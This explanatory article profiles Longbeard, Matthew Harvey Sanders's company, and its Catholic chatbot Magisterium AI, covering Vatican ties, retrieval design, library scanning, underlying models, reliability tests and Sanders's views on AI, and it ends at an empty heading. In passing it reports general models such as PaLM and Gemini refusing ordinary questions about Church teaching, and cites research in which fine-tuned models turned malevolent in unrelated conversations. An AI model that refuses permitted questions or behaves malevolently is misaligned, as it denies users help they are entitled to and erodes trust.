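# Longbeard and Magisterium AI: Matthew Harvey Sanders's Catholic AI company

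## What is Longbeard, and what is its standing with the Vatican?

Longbeard is a for-profit technology company that builds AI products for Catholics and Catholic institutions. Its best-known product is Magisterium AI, a chatbot that answers questions about the Catholic faith using a library of Church documents and cites the ones it used. The chatbot is named after the magisterium, a term for both the teaching authority of the pope and bishops and the body of teaching they issue. Matthew Harvey Sanders, a Canadian convert to Catholicism, founded and runs the company. Longbeard also sells Vulgate, software that turns scanned libraries into searchable text, and plans to release its own language model, Ephrem, in 2027.

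Magisterium AI runs on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which learns from a large body of text to predict and generate more. Such models sometimes hallucinate, presenting false statements or invented sources as fact. Longbeard says a chatbot tied to Church documents will do this less, and that its citations let readers check its answers. In 2023, Sanders explained in the National Catholic Register's *Magisterium AI* that he was aiming it mainly at people who teach the faith, such as priests writing homilies, catechism teachers, and parents instructing their children. The audience has since widened. Catholic Stand's *“Magisterium” is a Library and a Catholic ChatGPT*, a commentary that draws on a profile of Sanders by the Canadian broadcaster CBC, describes a growing number of lay users, many of them young Western men with questions about pornography, anger and guilt.

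### From web agency to chatbot

Sanders grew up Protestant. Forbes' *This Startup Is Building ChatGPT For Catholics* (May 2026), which gives his age as 44, reports that a high school crush made him curious about Catholicism and that he decided to convert in college. He remembers the process as confusing because Google gave him conflicting answers and he couldn't call his priest with every question. He later entered a seminary and left it, then worked for the Archdiocese of Toronto, where his duties included abuse cases, according to Catholic Stand. He said in Crux's *New Magisterium AI adds ecclesial twist to artificial intelligence* (2023) that he worked in the archdiocese's Office of Spiritual Affairs and that a tool like Magisterium AI "would have made my job a lot easier."

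Longbeard was founded in 2015 as a technology and design agency and is located in Irving, Texas, according to its company profile. Its clients were Catholic institutions, including the Holy See, the central government of the Church under the pope. In The Cognitive Revolution's *What is Catholic AI?*, a podcast interview from November 2025, Sanders said the company had worked for several dicasteries, or departments of the Holy See, and for archdioceses around the world. Thomas reports in *Longbeard CEO, Matthew Sanders Talks Magisterium AI, Bridging Faith and Technology* that this work included websites and web applications for the Holy See and for the Pontifical Oriental Institute, a school in Rome for the study of the Eastern Churches. One of the sites was for the Holy See's work with migrants and refugees, and Sanders presented it in front of Cardinal Michael Czerny.

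Sanders has given two accounts of how the chatbot began. He told Thomas that the Oriental Institute approached Longbeard because scholars had to travel to Rome to use its library, and that Longbeard responded with Magisterium AI and later Vulgate. At a forum covered in *Catholic chat bot*, a report on the website of the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops, he said his team learned that Catholics were asking ChatGPT doctrinal questions and wondered, "can we do this better than ChatGPT?" Forbes describes the same moment as Sanders spotting a business opportunity. Both accounts may well be true, but the first, in which a pontifical school asks for a tool, makes the product sound rather more like a Church commission than the second does.

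Magisterium AI launched in July 2023. The Pillar's *Theology and the machine* (2023) reported on 24 July that it drew on 456 Church documents. Sanders said on The Cognitive Revolution that he had only meant to add more testers, but a Catholic news network heard of the project and he gave it an interview, a decision he now calls stupid. The story went viral, the traffic crashed the service, and Longbeard could not get it running again. OpenAI, whose models it used, was short of computing capacity and reserved much of what it had for large corporate customers. Fr Philip Larrey, a philosopher at the Pontifical Lateran University who was advising Longbeard, appealed to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the service was back the next day. Sanders doubts that the company would exist without Altman's help.

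He took the rush of visitors as a sign of demand and, he says, dropped the agency business to work only on Catholic AI. He may not have dropped it completely at that point, because Thomas later described Longbeard as still building websites and applications for the Holy See. Thomas was writing well after the launch, since the chatbot's library had already grown past 5,700 magisterial documents.

### Users and money

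Most of the figures on Longbeard's size come from the company itself. In August 2023, a month after the launch, Crux reported use in more than 125 countries and answers in 10 languages. By November 2025, Sanders was claiming 165 countries. The number of countries is a poor measure of use, since a single user is enough to add one. Monthly users are a better measure, and the best figure comes from The Washington Post's *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?* (2025), which reported in July that the company "claims up to 100,000 monthly users." Even 100,000 would be fewer than one user for every ten thousand of the world's more than one billion Catholics.

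Longbeard is a small company, with 22 staff by Sanders's count in the Cognitive Revolution interview. He said subscriptions started at $3.99 a month, a price he chose so as not to shut out users in poorer countries. He believes nobody should have to pay to reach the Church's inherited teaching, so ordinary answers are free and the paid plan adds extras such as a voice mode and Bible commentary. He spoke of profit as a future goal, and he thinks much depends on Longbeard training its own model, because renting other companies' models makes every answer expensive.

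Longbeard also offers an API that lets other developers' apps send questions to Magisterium AI and display its answers. Hallow, which Sanders calls the world's largest prayer app, has built it in. Sanders also offers the API because reporters call Longbeard when someone else's badly made Catholic chatbot gives a wild answer, and he would rather such developers started with a system his team has already tested.

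Sanders expects recommendations to eventually bring Longbeard more revenue than subscriptions. A publisher would run its catalogue through Vulgate, which converts the texts into a form that a computer can match by meaning. When a user asked a question, Magisterium AI would answer from its own library and then suggest related books or videos from the publisher, with links. The publisher would regain readers it has been losing to chatbots, and Longbeard would earn money. As Sanders describes it, the plan keeps the answers separate from the suggestions, but it would still give the company a commercial interest in what appears next to an explanation of doctrine.

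There is very little evidence about outside investment in the company. PulseAugur's *Catholic AI chatbot startup Magisterium AI raises $3M* is a machine-written digest of the Forbes profile that gives the sum only in its headline and names no investors. Three million dollars would be a plausible round for a firm of this size, but a machine-written headline is weak evidence for it, and it is unclear who now owns a share of the company.

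### Ties to Church bodies

Longbeard's oldest tie to the Vatican is commercial. Vatican offices trusted the company to build websites and software, and bought both from it. Those purchases came years before Longbeard built its chatbot, so they are not evidence of how the Vatican views the chatbot's theology.

The link with the pontifical universities is closer, because they supply texts. In 2023 the Oriental Institute was digitizing 1,000 documents from its archives for the chatbot's database, according to Religion News Service's *Artificial intelligence program poised to shake up Catholic education, doctrine*. Longbeard also describes its scanning centre in Rome, the Alexandria Digitization Hub, as a joint venture with the Pontifical Gregorian University. The Holy See charters these schools. They can provide a project with books and considerable prestige, but they don't rule on doctrine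 for the Church.

Several of the priests and academics who praise Magisterium AI in the press also advise it. In Crux, Fr David Nazar, a Jesuit, called the app "a boon" for his students. He was then chair of Magisterium AI's scholarly advisory committee and rector of the Oriental Institute, whose library was being added to the product. Fr Michael Baggot, who teaches bioethics at the Regina Apostolorum university in Rome, sits on the scholarly advisory board. He described the chatbot as "a kind of digital librarian" in On Point's *Why the pope wants to 'disarm' AI*, a June 2026 radio broadcast that did disclose his role. Andreas Widmer of the Catholic University of America, who called the project's possibilities "endless", was also an adviser.

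The advisers may still be sincere, and they don't all say the same thing. Larrey, who chaired a separate product advisory board, overstated the product's reliability when he told Religion News Service in August 2023, "It's never going to give you a wrong or false answer." Sanders conceded to Crux the same month that the answers "are not always perfect", and Baggot warned in the National Catholic Register that any generative AI system can hallucinate, so users should always go back to the original documents. An adviser's warning probably deserves more weight than an adviser's praise. But all the advisers are helping Longbeard with its product, and their seats on its boards give them no power to approve it on the Church's behalf.

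Some press coverage calls for the same caution. Crux, a Catholic news site, has reported on Longbeard since the summer of the launch. Its November 2026 interview with Sanders, *Catholic AI leader likes new tech's chances to serve evangelization* (Shiner, 2026), disclosed that Longbeard had been "for many years a sponsor of this news organization." Crux's August 2023 interview, which quotes Sanders, Nazar and Larrey but no critic, has no such disclosure in its text. It is unclear whether the sponsorship had begun by then.

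### The Builders AI Forum and the pope's message

Longbeard's most visible connection with the Vatican is a conference called the Builders AI Forum. The forum, which began in 2024, brings together people who make AI products and people who run Church institutions, according to EWTN News' *‘We are all impacted by AI but nobody’s listening’ to one another* (2026). Sanders founded it, and the Gregorian University provides the venue. Baggot, a member, puts the group at about 200 Catholics who design, deploy or invest in AI.

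Pope Leo XIV wrote to the forum in November 2025, in a text the Holy See Press Office published as *Message of the Holy Father to participants in the “Builders AI Forum 2025”* (2025). He thanks the organizers and repeats the forum's stated aim of supporting "AI products that serve the Church's mission." He says technological innovation can be a "form of participation in the divine act of creation" and asks builders to make moral discernment part of their work. His list of worthy projects includes algorithms for Catholic education, which fairly describes what Longbeard sells. He does not name Longbeard, Magisterium AI, or any other company or product.

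USCCB's *Pope Leo XIV urges Catholic technologists to spread the Gospel with AI* (2025) reported that Nazar read the letter aloud to the participants. The letter greets a conference and encourages a whole field, but a casual observer could easily take it for a blessing on Longbeard, because Nazar advises the company and its chief executive founded the event. Catholics disagree about how far the letter can be read as support for a chatbot.

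Senior Vatican officials attended the 2026 forum in person on 5 and 6 November. Longbeard organized it, and Vincent Higgins was the forum's chief executive, according to Reed (2026), in *Fórum no Vaticano reúne gigantes da IA católica*. Cardinal Czerny, who had attended the launch of the migrants site and was one of the founders of the Vatican's commission on AI, gave opening remarks. He warned against treating learning as an isolated transaction. Maria Montserrat Alvarado, who heads the Dicastery for Communication, said that AI is a tool and not a person. Neither remark was about Longbeard's product. Bishop Stephen Wang of Arundel and Brighton, in England, did mention Magisterium AI while discussing the training of priests, and said that for many people the search for faith now starts with the internet and AI. He was speaking as an individual bishop who has run a seminary.

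Sanders has also addressed bishops outside the forum. He spoke to the Council of Bishops' Conferences of Europe in Rome and urged its members to put a Catholic view of AI before the public while opinion was still forming, according to ThePrint's *New AI platform for Catholics will answer spiritual questions, offer readings* (2026). The invitation shows that the bishops wanted to hear him on AI, but it isn't evidence that his software is reliable.

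### Has any Vatican body approved Magisterium AI?

Catholic Stand says outright that the Vatican "has not formally approved" Magisterium AI, and this appears to be correct. The statement comes from a commentator who is friendly to the product and calls the site invaluable. But the piece relies on the CBC profile and Sanders's blog, and gives no sign that anyone asked a Vatican office.

Sanders's own statements are better evidence. When Thomas asked how the Church had received the chatbot, he cited supportive notes from bishops, priests and religious in various countries, and a talk to a bishops' conference that went well. If he had Vatican approval, he would surely have led with it. He has also said that his product is "not a substitute for the authorities of the Church", and he told a critic of its name that "The AI is not the Magisterium."

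In November 2026, Sanders told Shiner that the Vatican's Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence could help establish "an authoritative Catholic benchmark", a common test of how faithfully different AI models represent Church teaching. Leo had approved the commission that May, and through it four dicasteries and three pontifical academies share information and draft policy on AI use. The proposal also suggests that Magisterium AI has not passed a Vatican test of this kind, since Sanders would have little reason to ask for one if it had. For now, he cites Longbeard's own measurements of the chatbot's faithfulness.

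## How does Magisterium AI produce an answer, and where do its texts come from?

Magisterium AI works mainly by retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When a user asks a question, it searches a library of Church documents, picks out passages that seem relevant, and gives them to a language model together with the question. The model then writes an answer based on those passages. RAG is also common outside the Church. SJSU Library's *How It Works*, for example, describes a research assistant at San José State University that does much the same with academic abstracts.

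### From question to answer

USCCB reported that Sanders demonstrated the chatbot at a forum in Rome in April 2024 with the question "What does the church say about Islam?" A RAG system normally prepares for such questions by splitting its documents into short chunks and converting each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that chunks about similar things get similar numbers. It then converts the question in the same way and retrieves the chunks whose numbers are closest. In an example from the CFA Institute, a question about market risks retrieves the most relevant sentences from an Apple earnings call.

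A search like this can find passages that share no words with the question. In *Magisterium AI vs Large Language Models*, Wang (2025) reports that the theologian Kenny Ang compared the chatbot with the Index Thomisticus, an older tool for finding particular terms. Unlike the index, the chatbot can find a discussion of an idea even when the user doesn't have the right word.

The model receives the retrieved passages, the question, and standing instructions that Longbeard has revised many times. Sanders says the system always supplies the relevant documents on the most basic points of doctrine, where a wrong answer would do the most damage. In the Islam example, the answer began "The Church regards Muslims with esteem", then gave more detail and linked to six magisterial documents.

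Searching by meaning can't answer some questions, such as which Mass readings are for today, because it finds texts that discuss the readings without identifying the day's. Longbeard therefore built separate tools that fetch the day's readings and the Divine Office, the Church's daily cycle of prayers. Sanders calls the whole arrangement a "compound AI system."

For Magisterium AI, Longbeard has used models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic trained on text from far beyond the Church. Training a model means running text through it and adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts text better. The chatbot draws on Church documents after that training, when somebody asks a question. News reports often describe it as trained on Church documents, and Longbeard has advertised it as "trained exclusively" on them, but both descriptions are imprecise.

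The difference matters because the model can still draw on everything else it learned. Ang (2025), in *Magisterium AI in Theological Inquiry and Religious Education*, asked whether a Catholic should watch *Titanic* or *Game of Thrones* and got detailed answers that showed knowledge of both, which is unlikely to have come from papal documents. When he asked about *Conclave*, a 2024 film, the answer was vaguer and drew largely on web search results. Yet in a London lecture in December 2025, Sanders (2025) said the chatbot "does not scour the open internet." Longbeard may have removed web search by then, but in May 2025 the system was less closed than its publicity suggests.

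### What is in the library

The library has grown about seventyfold since the launch, going by the published counts.

| Date | Documents | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 456 | The Pillar |
| September 2023 | 3,600 | Ang |
| April 2024 | Over 5,700 magisterial documents and over 2,300 other works | USCCB |
| April 2025 | 26,323 | Ang |
| July 2025 | 27,000 | The Washington Post |
| November 2025 | Over 28,000 | The Cognitive Revolution |
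| December 2025 | Over 29,000 | Sanders |
| May 2026 | Over 32,000 | Forbes |

The document counts are rough and appear to come from Longbeard. Sanders remembers starting with around 600 documents, somewhat more than The Pillar reported. He also says a single document can be a very long book, so the counts are a poor guide to the amount of text.

The first library held basic works such as the Code of Canon Law and the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching. These suited straightforward questions about doctrine. But within three weeks of the launch, according to Forbes, users were describing personal and moral problems and asking what the Church would say to them. The Catechism sets out principles but doesn't apply them to a particular marriage or illness. The chatbot handled these questions so badly that Longbeard considered shutting it down. Sanders told The Cognitive Revolution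 that he kept it going because its users would otherwise have gone back to ChatGPT.

Sanders's remedy was to add papal homilies and general audiences, the popes' regular public talks. In these, popes apply difficult theology to ordinary life in about ten minutes. With enough of them in the library, a search can find a pope discussing a situation like the user's, leaving less for the model to infer. Sanders says this made "a huge difference", though he gave no measurements.

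Homilies can help only to a limited extent. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, asked the chatbot whether he should take a drug that would give him a thousand healthy years. He recalled that it said no, because the drug would change human nature too radically, but that curing diseases one by one would be fine. This may be a reasonable inference from Catholic teaching, but a user could read every document cited and still not know whether the Church would agree. Labenz also asked if he could make his confession to the chatbot, and it sent him to a priest. That question was easier because the rule is well established, but getting it right is important when people bring the chatbot their private troubles.

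The library also holds academic articles and works by theologians and saints, which are not magisterial. One user told Longbeard to remove everything except official teaching. Ang disagrees, and he has a good argument. The magisterium has never ruled on most questions about Scripture or history, such as what "fire" symbolizes in Matthew 3:11, so a chatbot restricted to official texts could offer little help with them.

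A mixed library has to be ranked, and similarity of meaning doesn't show how authoritative a text is. Ang proposes prioritizing recent documents and authoritative ones, while watching for old wording that now misleads. He cites a complaint from July 2023, when the chatbot explained the ban on women priests by quoting a text attributed to Thomas Aquinas that places women in a "state of subjection." Longbeard has since fixed that answer, which now relies on modern Church documents.

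In Religion News Service's *The dangers of letting AI represent Catholic teaching*, a columnist describes a similar problem with answers about women deacons. The columnist asked the chatbot about Church teaching on the subject three times. It cited two articles from a conservative academic journal and concluded that the Church "definitively teaches" that women cannot be ordained deacons. The columnist objects that the Church is still discussing the question. On this account, the chatbot presented scholars' opinions from real articles as settled doctrine, rather than hallucinating in the usual sense. That mistake is easy to miss in a product named after the magisterium.

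Users can't reliably correct for this by choosing their own sources. When Ang asked about blessings and told the chatbot to ignore *Fiducia Supplicans*, a recent Vatican document on the subject, it cited the document anyway.

### Scanning the Roman libraries

Many of the books Longbeard wants exist only on paper. Catholic World Report's *Vatican and other Catholic libraries turn to AI and robotics to digitize* (2025) describes how the company digitizes them. At the Alexandria Digitization Hub in central Rome, a robotic scanner turns the pages of old books at up to 2,500 pages an hour. Vulgate, Longbeard's library software, converts the images into text and the text into embeddings, which Sanders calls a "vector map" of Catholic thought. Sanders estimates that a scholar can search, summarize or translate a book about an hour after it is scanned. He says he used Vulgate to read a Latin papal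 document about Thomas More that nobody had translated.

The project began with the Pontifical Oriental Institute, whose library holds 200,000 volumes on Eastern Christianity. By October 2025, Longbeard was working on the historic collections of the Gregorian and the Salesian Pontifical University. It planned to add books from the Pontifical University of St. Thomas Aquinas, the Venerable English College and several religious orders.

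It is unclear how many books the hub has finished. If the Oriental Institute's volumes average 300 pages, one scanner running at top speed would need 24,000 hours for that collection alone, or about twelve years of ordinary working weeks. Each institution decides whether to make its scanned texts public or keep them private.

The Vatican Library is digitizing its own manuscripts and is more wary of automation. Timothy Janz, its former vice prefect, told Catholic World Report that scholars often value a manuscript for a single letter that differs from other copies, so a transcription with "99.9% accuracy" is "basically useless" to them. Sanders agrees that this work needs human experts, but he argues that an imperfect text is still good enough to search, and that scholars can then consult the originals.

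Both are right for their own purposes, and Magisterium AI's purpose is closer to Sanders's. One wrong letter will rarely stop a search from finding a passage, but a lost "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence about doctrine. Sanders told The Cognitive Revolution that he wants to entirely remove people from the process of adding books, which would leave nobody to catch such an error before it reached a user.

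At a conference in May 2025, Sanders answered a question about Western bias in the chatbot's sources. Wang reports that he cited the scanning hub and Longbeard's efforts to include more varied theology. The Oriental Institute's books support his answer for Eastern Christianity, but they do less to represent Catholic writing from Latin America or sub-Saharan Africa, and scanning libraries in Rome will mostly yield what Roman institutions chose to collect. Sanders also ruled out filling gaps with AI-generated Catholic texts, saying this would damage trust.

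### The models underneath

Longbeard has several times changed the model that writes the answers. Sanders told The Cognitive Revolution that the company started with OpenAI, then tried Google's PaLM, which refused to answer some questions about Church teaching. It moved on to Anthropic's Claude and later to Google's Gemini, which had improved. By November 2025 it was using an open-weight model from OpenAI, which anyone can download and run. The model was hosted by Groq, a company that specializes in running models quickly. Longbeard had also tested Chinese models but rejected them, partly over censorship and partly because they sometimes switched into Chinese mid-conversation.

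Six months later, Forbes reported that the chatbot relied on "existing Gemini and GPT models." "GPT" could mean the same open-weight model, but the mention of Gemini suggests that Longbeard had gone back to Google for at least some of the work. Sanders had said he would switch "in a heartbeat" if another model did better on his tests. Each switch can change the answers even when the library stays the same, so a 2024 test of Magisterium AI may not reflect the answers it gives now.

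### Ephrem

Longbeard tried to make a general model more Catholic by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on Church texts, but abandoned the approach. Sanders thinks fine-tuning can give a model the right personality, but he found that it failed on the "long tail", the many unusual questions that users ask. Labenz, who co-authored a paper on the side effects of fine-tuning, thought this plausible. In the paper's experiments, models trained on insecure code or bad medical advice began behaving malevolently in unrelated conversations.

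Sanders concluded that only a model trained from scratch could be fully aligned with the Church. The result so far is Ephrem, whose second version has 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. That is small for a language model, so Ephrem is cheap to run, and Sanders hopes it will work on a home computer. Cost is a serious concern because the service has few paying customers. Ang reports that 353 of the 510,173 people who had used Magisterium AI by April 2025 had Pro accounts.

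A model needs a great deal of text to become good at reasoning or at many languages, and Catholic texts alone don't provide enough. Longbeard has to mix in outside data, which brings in some of the influences it wanted to avoid. It then tries to train the model to use the outside data for skills such as understanding Korean, while taking its doctrine from the Catholic texts. Sanders calls this "a messy process" and has talked about settling for six languages instead of twenty. Magisterium AI, which uses other companies' models, already works in more than 50 by his count.

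In his London lecture, Sanders argued that the Church has an advantage because its texts don't contradict one another, so a small model can learn from them efficiently. This overstates their consistency. Aquinas defends the death penalty, which the current Catechism calls inadmissible, and the 1983 Code of Canon Law replaced the code of 1917. Theologians can explain such changes as development, but a model trained on both versions still has to learn which one is in force.

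Longbeard's timetable has slipped, or at least lengthened. In November 2025, Sanders hoped to finish training Ephrem 3 by the end of the year and then test it alongside the existing system. He has not said publicly whether Ephrem 3 met that deadline. By mid-2026 he was announcing an Ephrem assistant for 2027, which ThePrint describes as a personal spiritual companion that will suggest prayers and readings. The assistant would still depend on secular AI for its hardest questions. It is meant to remove the user's identity, send the question to a much larger commercial model, and check the reply against Church teaching.

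### How reliable are the answers?

Fr Philip Larrey claimed in 2023 that Magisterium AI would never give a false answer, and he based this on the quality of its sources. He told Religion News Service that official Church documents were a small and consistent body of text. Even with good sources, though, answers can be wrong, because the search can miss the right document or the model can misread the one it gets. Fr Michael Baggot made a more cautious claim that summer in Hot Air's *Hey Catholics* (2023), calling the chatbot "much less prone" to false or misleading answers than general systems.

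By the following April, the chatbot had provided a clear counterexample to Larrey's claim. It answered "no" when asked if a priest could bless people in a same-sex relationship, although the Vatican had recently said that priests sometimes could. Sanders told Catholic News Service, in the story carried by USCCB, that users who doubted an answer should talk to a human being. In November 2025 he acknowledged that the system could still make mistakes. He was planning a second AI that would score every answer and flag the bad ones for his staff. He said in London that Longbeard advises users never to take an AI's word "on faith alone."

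The most specific performance figure Sanders has given is for Ephrem 2, which the public can't use. He told The Cognitive Revolution that it beat comparable models on Longbeard's fidelity benchmark by an order of magnitude, then corrected himself and said it was 50% better than the next one. The benchmark is unpublished, so the 50% figure is hard to interpret. It could mean, for example, that Ephrem 2 scored 30 out of 100 and the next model 20, or that they scored 90 and 60.

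Ang's January 2025 comparison is the nearest thing to an outside test of Magisterium AI. He put three hard theological questions to Magisterium AI, ChatGPT, Gemini and Truthly, another Catholic chatbot. One asked how to reconcile Pope Francis's remark that all religions are paths to God with earlier teaching. Ang preferred Magisterium AI's answer to ChatGPT's, though the excerpts he prints make nearly the same argument. On the death penalty, he found the answers from Magisterium AI, ChatGPT and Truthly comparable, with Magisterium AI's better organized. Gemini declined to answer either of these two questions.

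His third question was about fifteenth-century popes who let certain abbots ordain others, even though the abbots were priests and not bishops. ChatGPT answered that such ordinations would be invalid, though the Church has never declared them so. Magisterium AI handled the history better, but it cited only the Code of Canon Law and gave no source for its explanation of the exceptions. Gemini did about as well as Magisterium AI.

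This is weak evidence for a modest advantage over the ChatGPT of early 2025. Ang picked the questions and judged the answers himself, knowing which system had written each one. Longbeard also gave him confidential company material for the article, although he declares no conflict of interest and criticizes the product freely. For example, he found Magisterium AI's seven paragraphs on why the Holy Spirit came only after Jesus's Ascension vaguer than two paragraphs from the website Catholic Answers.

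Larger tests exist, but they cover other systems. TrueCatholic's *How faithful is your AI to Catholic teaching?* (2026) tested five general models on 50 questions, with an AI judge scoring the answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, with 3.00 out of 5, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 2.56. TrueCatholic's own product, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 2,700 lines of instructions, got 5.00. The company wrote both the instructions and the test, as it acknowledges. The scoring also penalizes neutrality, so a model can lose points for accurately describing Catholic belief as what Catholics believe. TrueCatholic says it left out Magisterium AI because it tested only models available through standard APIs, which is a little odd because Longbeard sells access through an API.

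Bierzyński (2026), in *Proclaiming the truth about marriage in the AI era*, asked 15 general chatbots to rate 20 statements of Catholic marriage teaching from 1 to 5. The average rating was 2.17. But he told the models to answer from their own "personal and contemporary" moral perspective, so the ratings measure whether they endorsed the teaching. Somebody consulting Magisterium AI needs the teaching explained correctly, which these ratings don't measure.

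Academic benchmarks are getting more careful. *FaithfulBench* (2026) includes 76 Catholic scenarios, each tied to particular paragraphs of the Catechism and reviewed by an outside expert. *When AI Is Your Pastor* (2026) covers Christian teaching more broadly and scores 8,792 answers from 14 models under four sets of instructions. Testing Magisterium AI's underlying model the same way, with and without its library, would show how much the library helps. In *C4* (2026), von Däniken, Cieliebak and Deriu released a multilingual test built on the Catechism specifically for RAG systems. No independent group appears to have published a score for Magisterium AI on any of these benchmarks.

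## What does Sanders say about AI, and how does it compare with Vatican teaching?

Sanders and the Vatican largely agree about what could go wrong with AI but differ over what to do about it. Sanders expects machines to take most paid work and sees little point in campaigning for a slowdown. He thinks Catholics should build their own AI, which is what his company sells.

Most of the relevant teaching is in two documents. The Vatican's dicasteries for doctrine and for culture and education issued *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence, on 28 January 2025 with Pope Francis's approval. *Antiqua et Nova* describes AI as a product of human intelligence, not a form of it (paragraph 35). Pope Leo XIV presented *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical, on 25 May 2026. An encyclical is a papal teaching letter and carries more authority than a dicastery's note. Leo signed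 it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the Industrial Revolution, according to Georgetown University's *Pope Leo XIV Laid Out His Vision for AI*. In Clooney and Zegarra (2026), the Harvard theologian Francis Clooney observes that Leo says little about what AI is and refers readers to documents such as *Antiqua et Nova*.

Sanders does not appear to have published a reply to *Antiqua et Nova*. In his November 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Nathan Labenz mentioned the note and several papal statements, and asked Sanders what he thought of the popes' views on AI. Sanders said the popes had good advisers and saw both the promise and the danger of the technology. He didn't discuss the note, so a comparison with it has to rely on his general views. But he has responded directly to the encyclical, whose launch he attended.

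### The golden path and the dark path

Sanders gave the fullest account of his outlook in his Advent lecture at St Patrick's Church in London on 5 December 2025. He described a "dark path" on which automation makes human labour nearly worthless, while transhumanism, the project of using technology to overcome human biological limits, teaches people to despise their bodies. People without work or purpose then settle for virtual worlds and AI companions. He thinks this will happen by default because it is the comfortable option.

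On the "golden path", machines take over drudgery and people spend the time they gain on family, service and prayer. Sanders connects this to the Incarnation, the Christian belief that God took on a human body, which he takes to mean that bodies and their limits are good. He thinks reaching the golden path depends less on regulation than on moral and spiritual formation, and he calls evangelization "the single most important task of the AI age."

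The dicasteries also see the challenges of a technological society as ultimately spiritual, and in paragraph 111 they call for "an intensification of spirituality." But Sanders then presented Ephrem, Longbeard's planned home assistant, as "the ultimate application" of the golden path. A listener could accept everything he said about formation and still doubt that it requires new software.

### Is AI a tool, and could it be conscious?

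*Antiqua et Nova* calls generative AI "a tool, not a person" (paragraph 59). It says such systems can perform tasks but cannot think (paragraph 12), and cannot feel empathy because emotions involve the whole person, including the body (paragraph 61).

Sanders also calls AI a tool, but he holds the view less firmly. He told The Cognitive Revolution that some of the pope's advisers engage in "wishful thinking" because the idea that AI might be more than a tool is "freaky." He describes current systems as increasingly intelligent, by which he means they can model the world, remember, reason and plan. This is close to the functional definition of intelligence that the dicasteries criticize in paragraphs 10 and 11. Part of the disagreement is about the word itself. The dicasteries use "intelligence" for something that involves a person's body, feelings and relationships, and Sanders doesn't say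 AI has those. But Labenz worried that people who hear that AI can't really reason will underestimate what it can do.

Sanders treats sentience as a separate question. He named subjective experience, awareness, emotions and memory as its four hallmarks, and was not convinced that current systems have any of them. He said he wouldn't concede that machine sentience was possible, then added that anything was possible, since he isn't God. He believes consciousness comes from God, so a conscious machine would mean God had willed it. He also thinks Catholics lack an agreed definition of consciousness, and he has used the Builders AI Forum to encourage Catholic thinkers to work on one.

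The dicasteries don't discuss machine consciousness by name, but their account of AI largely rules it out. They write in paragraph 39 that only humans, not machines, are self-aware enough to follow a conscience. In a footnote, they add that even a future AI that seemed truly intelligent would "remain functional in nature."

Sanders would acknowledge a machine as sentient if it met every test for sentience and nobody could show that it wasn't sentient. This is mainly because he thinks abusing a lifelike robot would be bad for the abuser's soul, whether or not the robot felt anything. That is a good reason not to abuse robots, but it doesn't require anyone to call them sentient. *Antiqua et nova* warns against ever misrepresenting AI as a person (paragraph 62).

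He left these doubts out of the London lecture a few weeks later. There he said he wanted Catholics to be able to tell a superintelligence, "You are a tool. I am a person." But he also contrasted "the tools of the past and the minds of the future."

### Work

Sanders expects about 80% of today's jobs to disappear. He cited no study and gave no firm date. He argues that competition will push employers towards machines, which need no benefits and can work almost around the clock. In London he predicted that office jobs would go first and manual jobs would follow as robots improved. He is optimistic about where this leads but worried about the transition, which he thinks politicians and AI companies have reasons not to discuss honestly.

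When Labenz asked whether the Church might support a universal basic income, Sanders said it would be "a necessity". He imagines what he jokingly calls an "Etsy economy", in which people make things because they feel born to, and some buyers pay extra for human work. People would also have more time to raise their children, help their neighbours and farm.

In London, however, he described basic income combined with endless digital distraction as "a recipe for despair." The two statements are compatible, because an income can keep people fed without giving them anything worthwhile to do. But someone who heard only the lecture could easily have thought he opposed basic income.

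The dicasteries are less willing to accept job losses. In paragraph 70 they quote Francis's view that technology should not increasingly replace human work, because this would be "detrimental to humanity." They warn in paragraph 68 that replacing workers could enrich a few and impoverish many. Kim Daniels, who directs Georgetown's Initiative on Catholic Social Thought and Public Life, says Leo likewise wants AI to empower workers rather than replace them.

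Sanders's forecast of mass job losses doesn't contradict this teaching, since he could expect them without approving of them. But he welcomes much of what he thinks would follow. His Etsy economy would keep some of the benefits of work described in paragraph 69 of *Antiqua et Nova*, such as personal growth and the "exchange of gifts." It would also leave most people dependent on whoever paid the universal income, a problem he doesn't address. *Antiqua et Nova* takes no position on such an income.

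He sounded more worried after the encyclical. In a commentary for the Archdiocese of Toronto, which the Catholic Register excerpted as *Matthew Harvey Sanders on 'Magnifica Humanitas'* (2026), he called the outlook for young workers "sobering." He cited Anthropic head Dario Amodei's warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, and Leo's warning about "forced inactivity."

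### Who should control AI?

In paragraph 53, the dicasteries object to the concentration of power over AI in the hands of "a few powerful companies." Sanders agrees, and warned his London audience that they could become "digital serfs." He bases his remedy on subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that decisions belong at the lowest level able to make them well. He concludes that people should have sovereign AI, which they run themselves instead of renting from a large company, and that developers should release open-source models.

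The dicasteries also appeal to subsidiarity but don't draw the same conclusion. In paragraph 110, they call on everyone from individual users and families to governments and international organizations to take responsibility at their proper level, but they don't mention open-source models. Subsidiarity alone can't settle whether to release such models, because that depends on who can handle the technology safely.

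Sanders argues that wide access to powerful AI would keep people from being helpless if somebody used it for "some dark purpose." But he also worries about angry people who want to lash out, like the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. They could also download an open model, and its developer couldn't take it back. Labenz told him that parts of the open-source vision were scary for now, and Sanders didn't answer the point.

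Leo's criticism of concentrated power extends to the values that companies put into their models. In the National Catholic Register's *A Hopeful Document*, the philosopher Steven Umbrello called this the encyclical's most original contribution. By his account, Leo warns that efforts to align AI with human values will fail if a few people and companies supply the morality, and says that standards for AI need open discussion.

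Sanders makes a similar point. "Whoever owns a system decides what it will and won't say," he told Shiner in November 2026. This is also true of Longbeard, a private company that the Church doesn't control. In London, Sanders said Longbeard wanted to "be the infrastructure" on which other Catholic developers build. A diocese that replaced ChatGPT with Magisterium AI would still depend on a supplier, though one closer to its beliefs. Ephrem could reduce that dependence if people could run it at home, inspect it and change it.

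### Catastrophic risk and the case for slowing down

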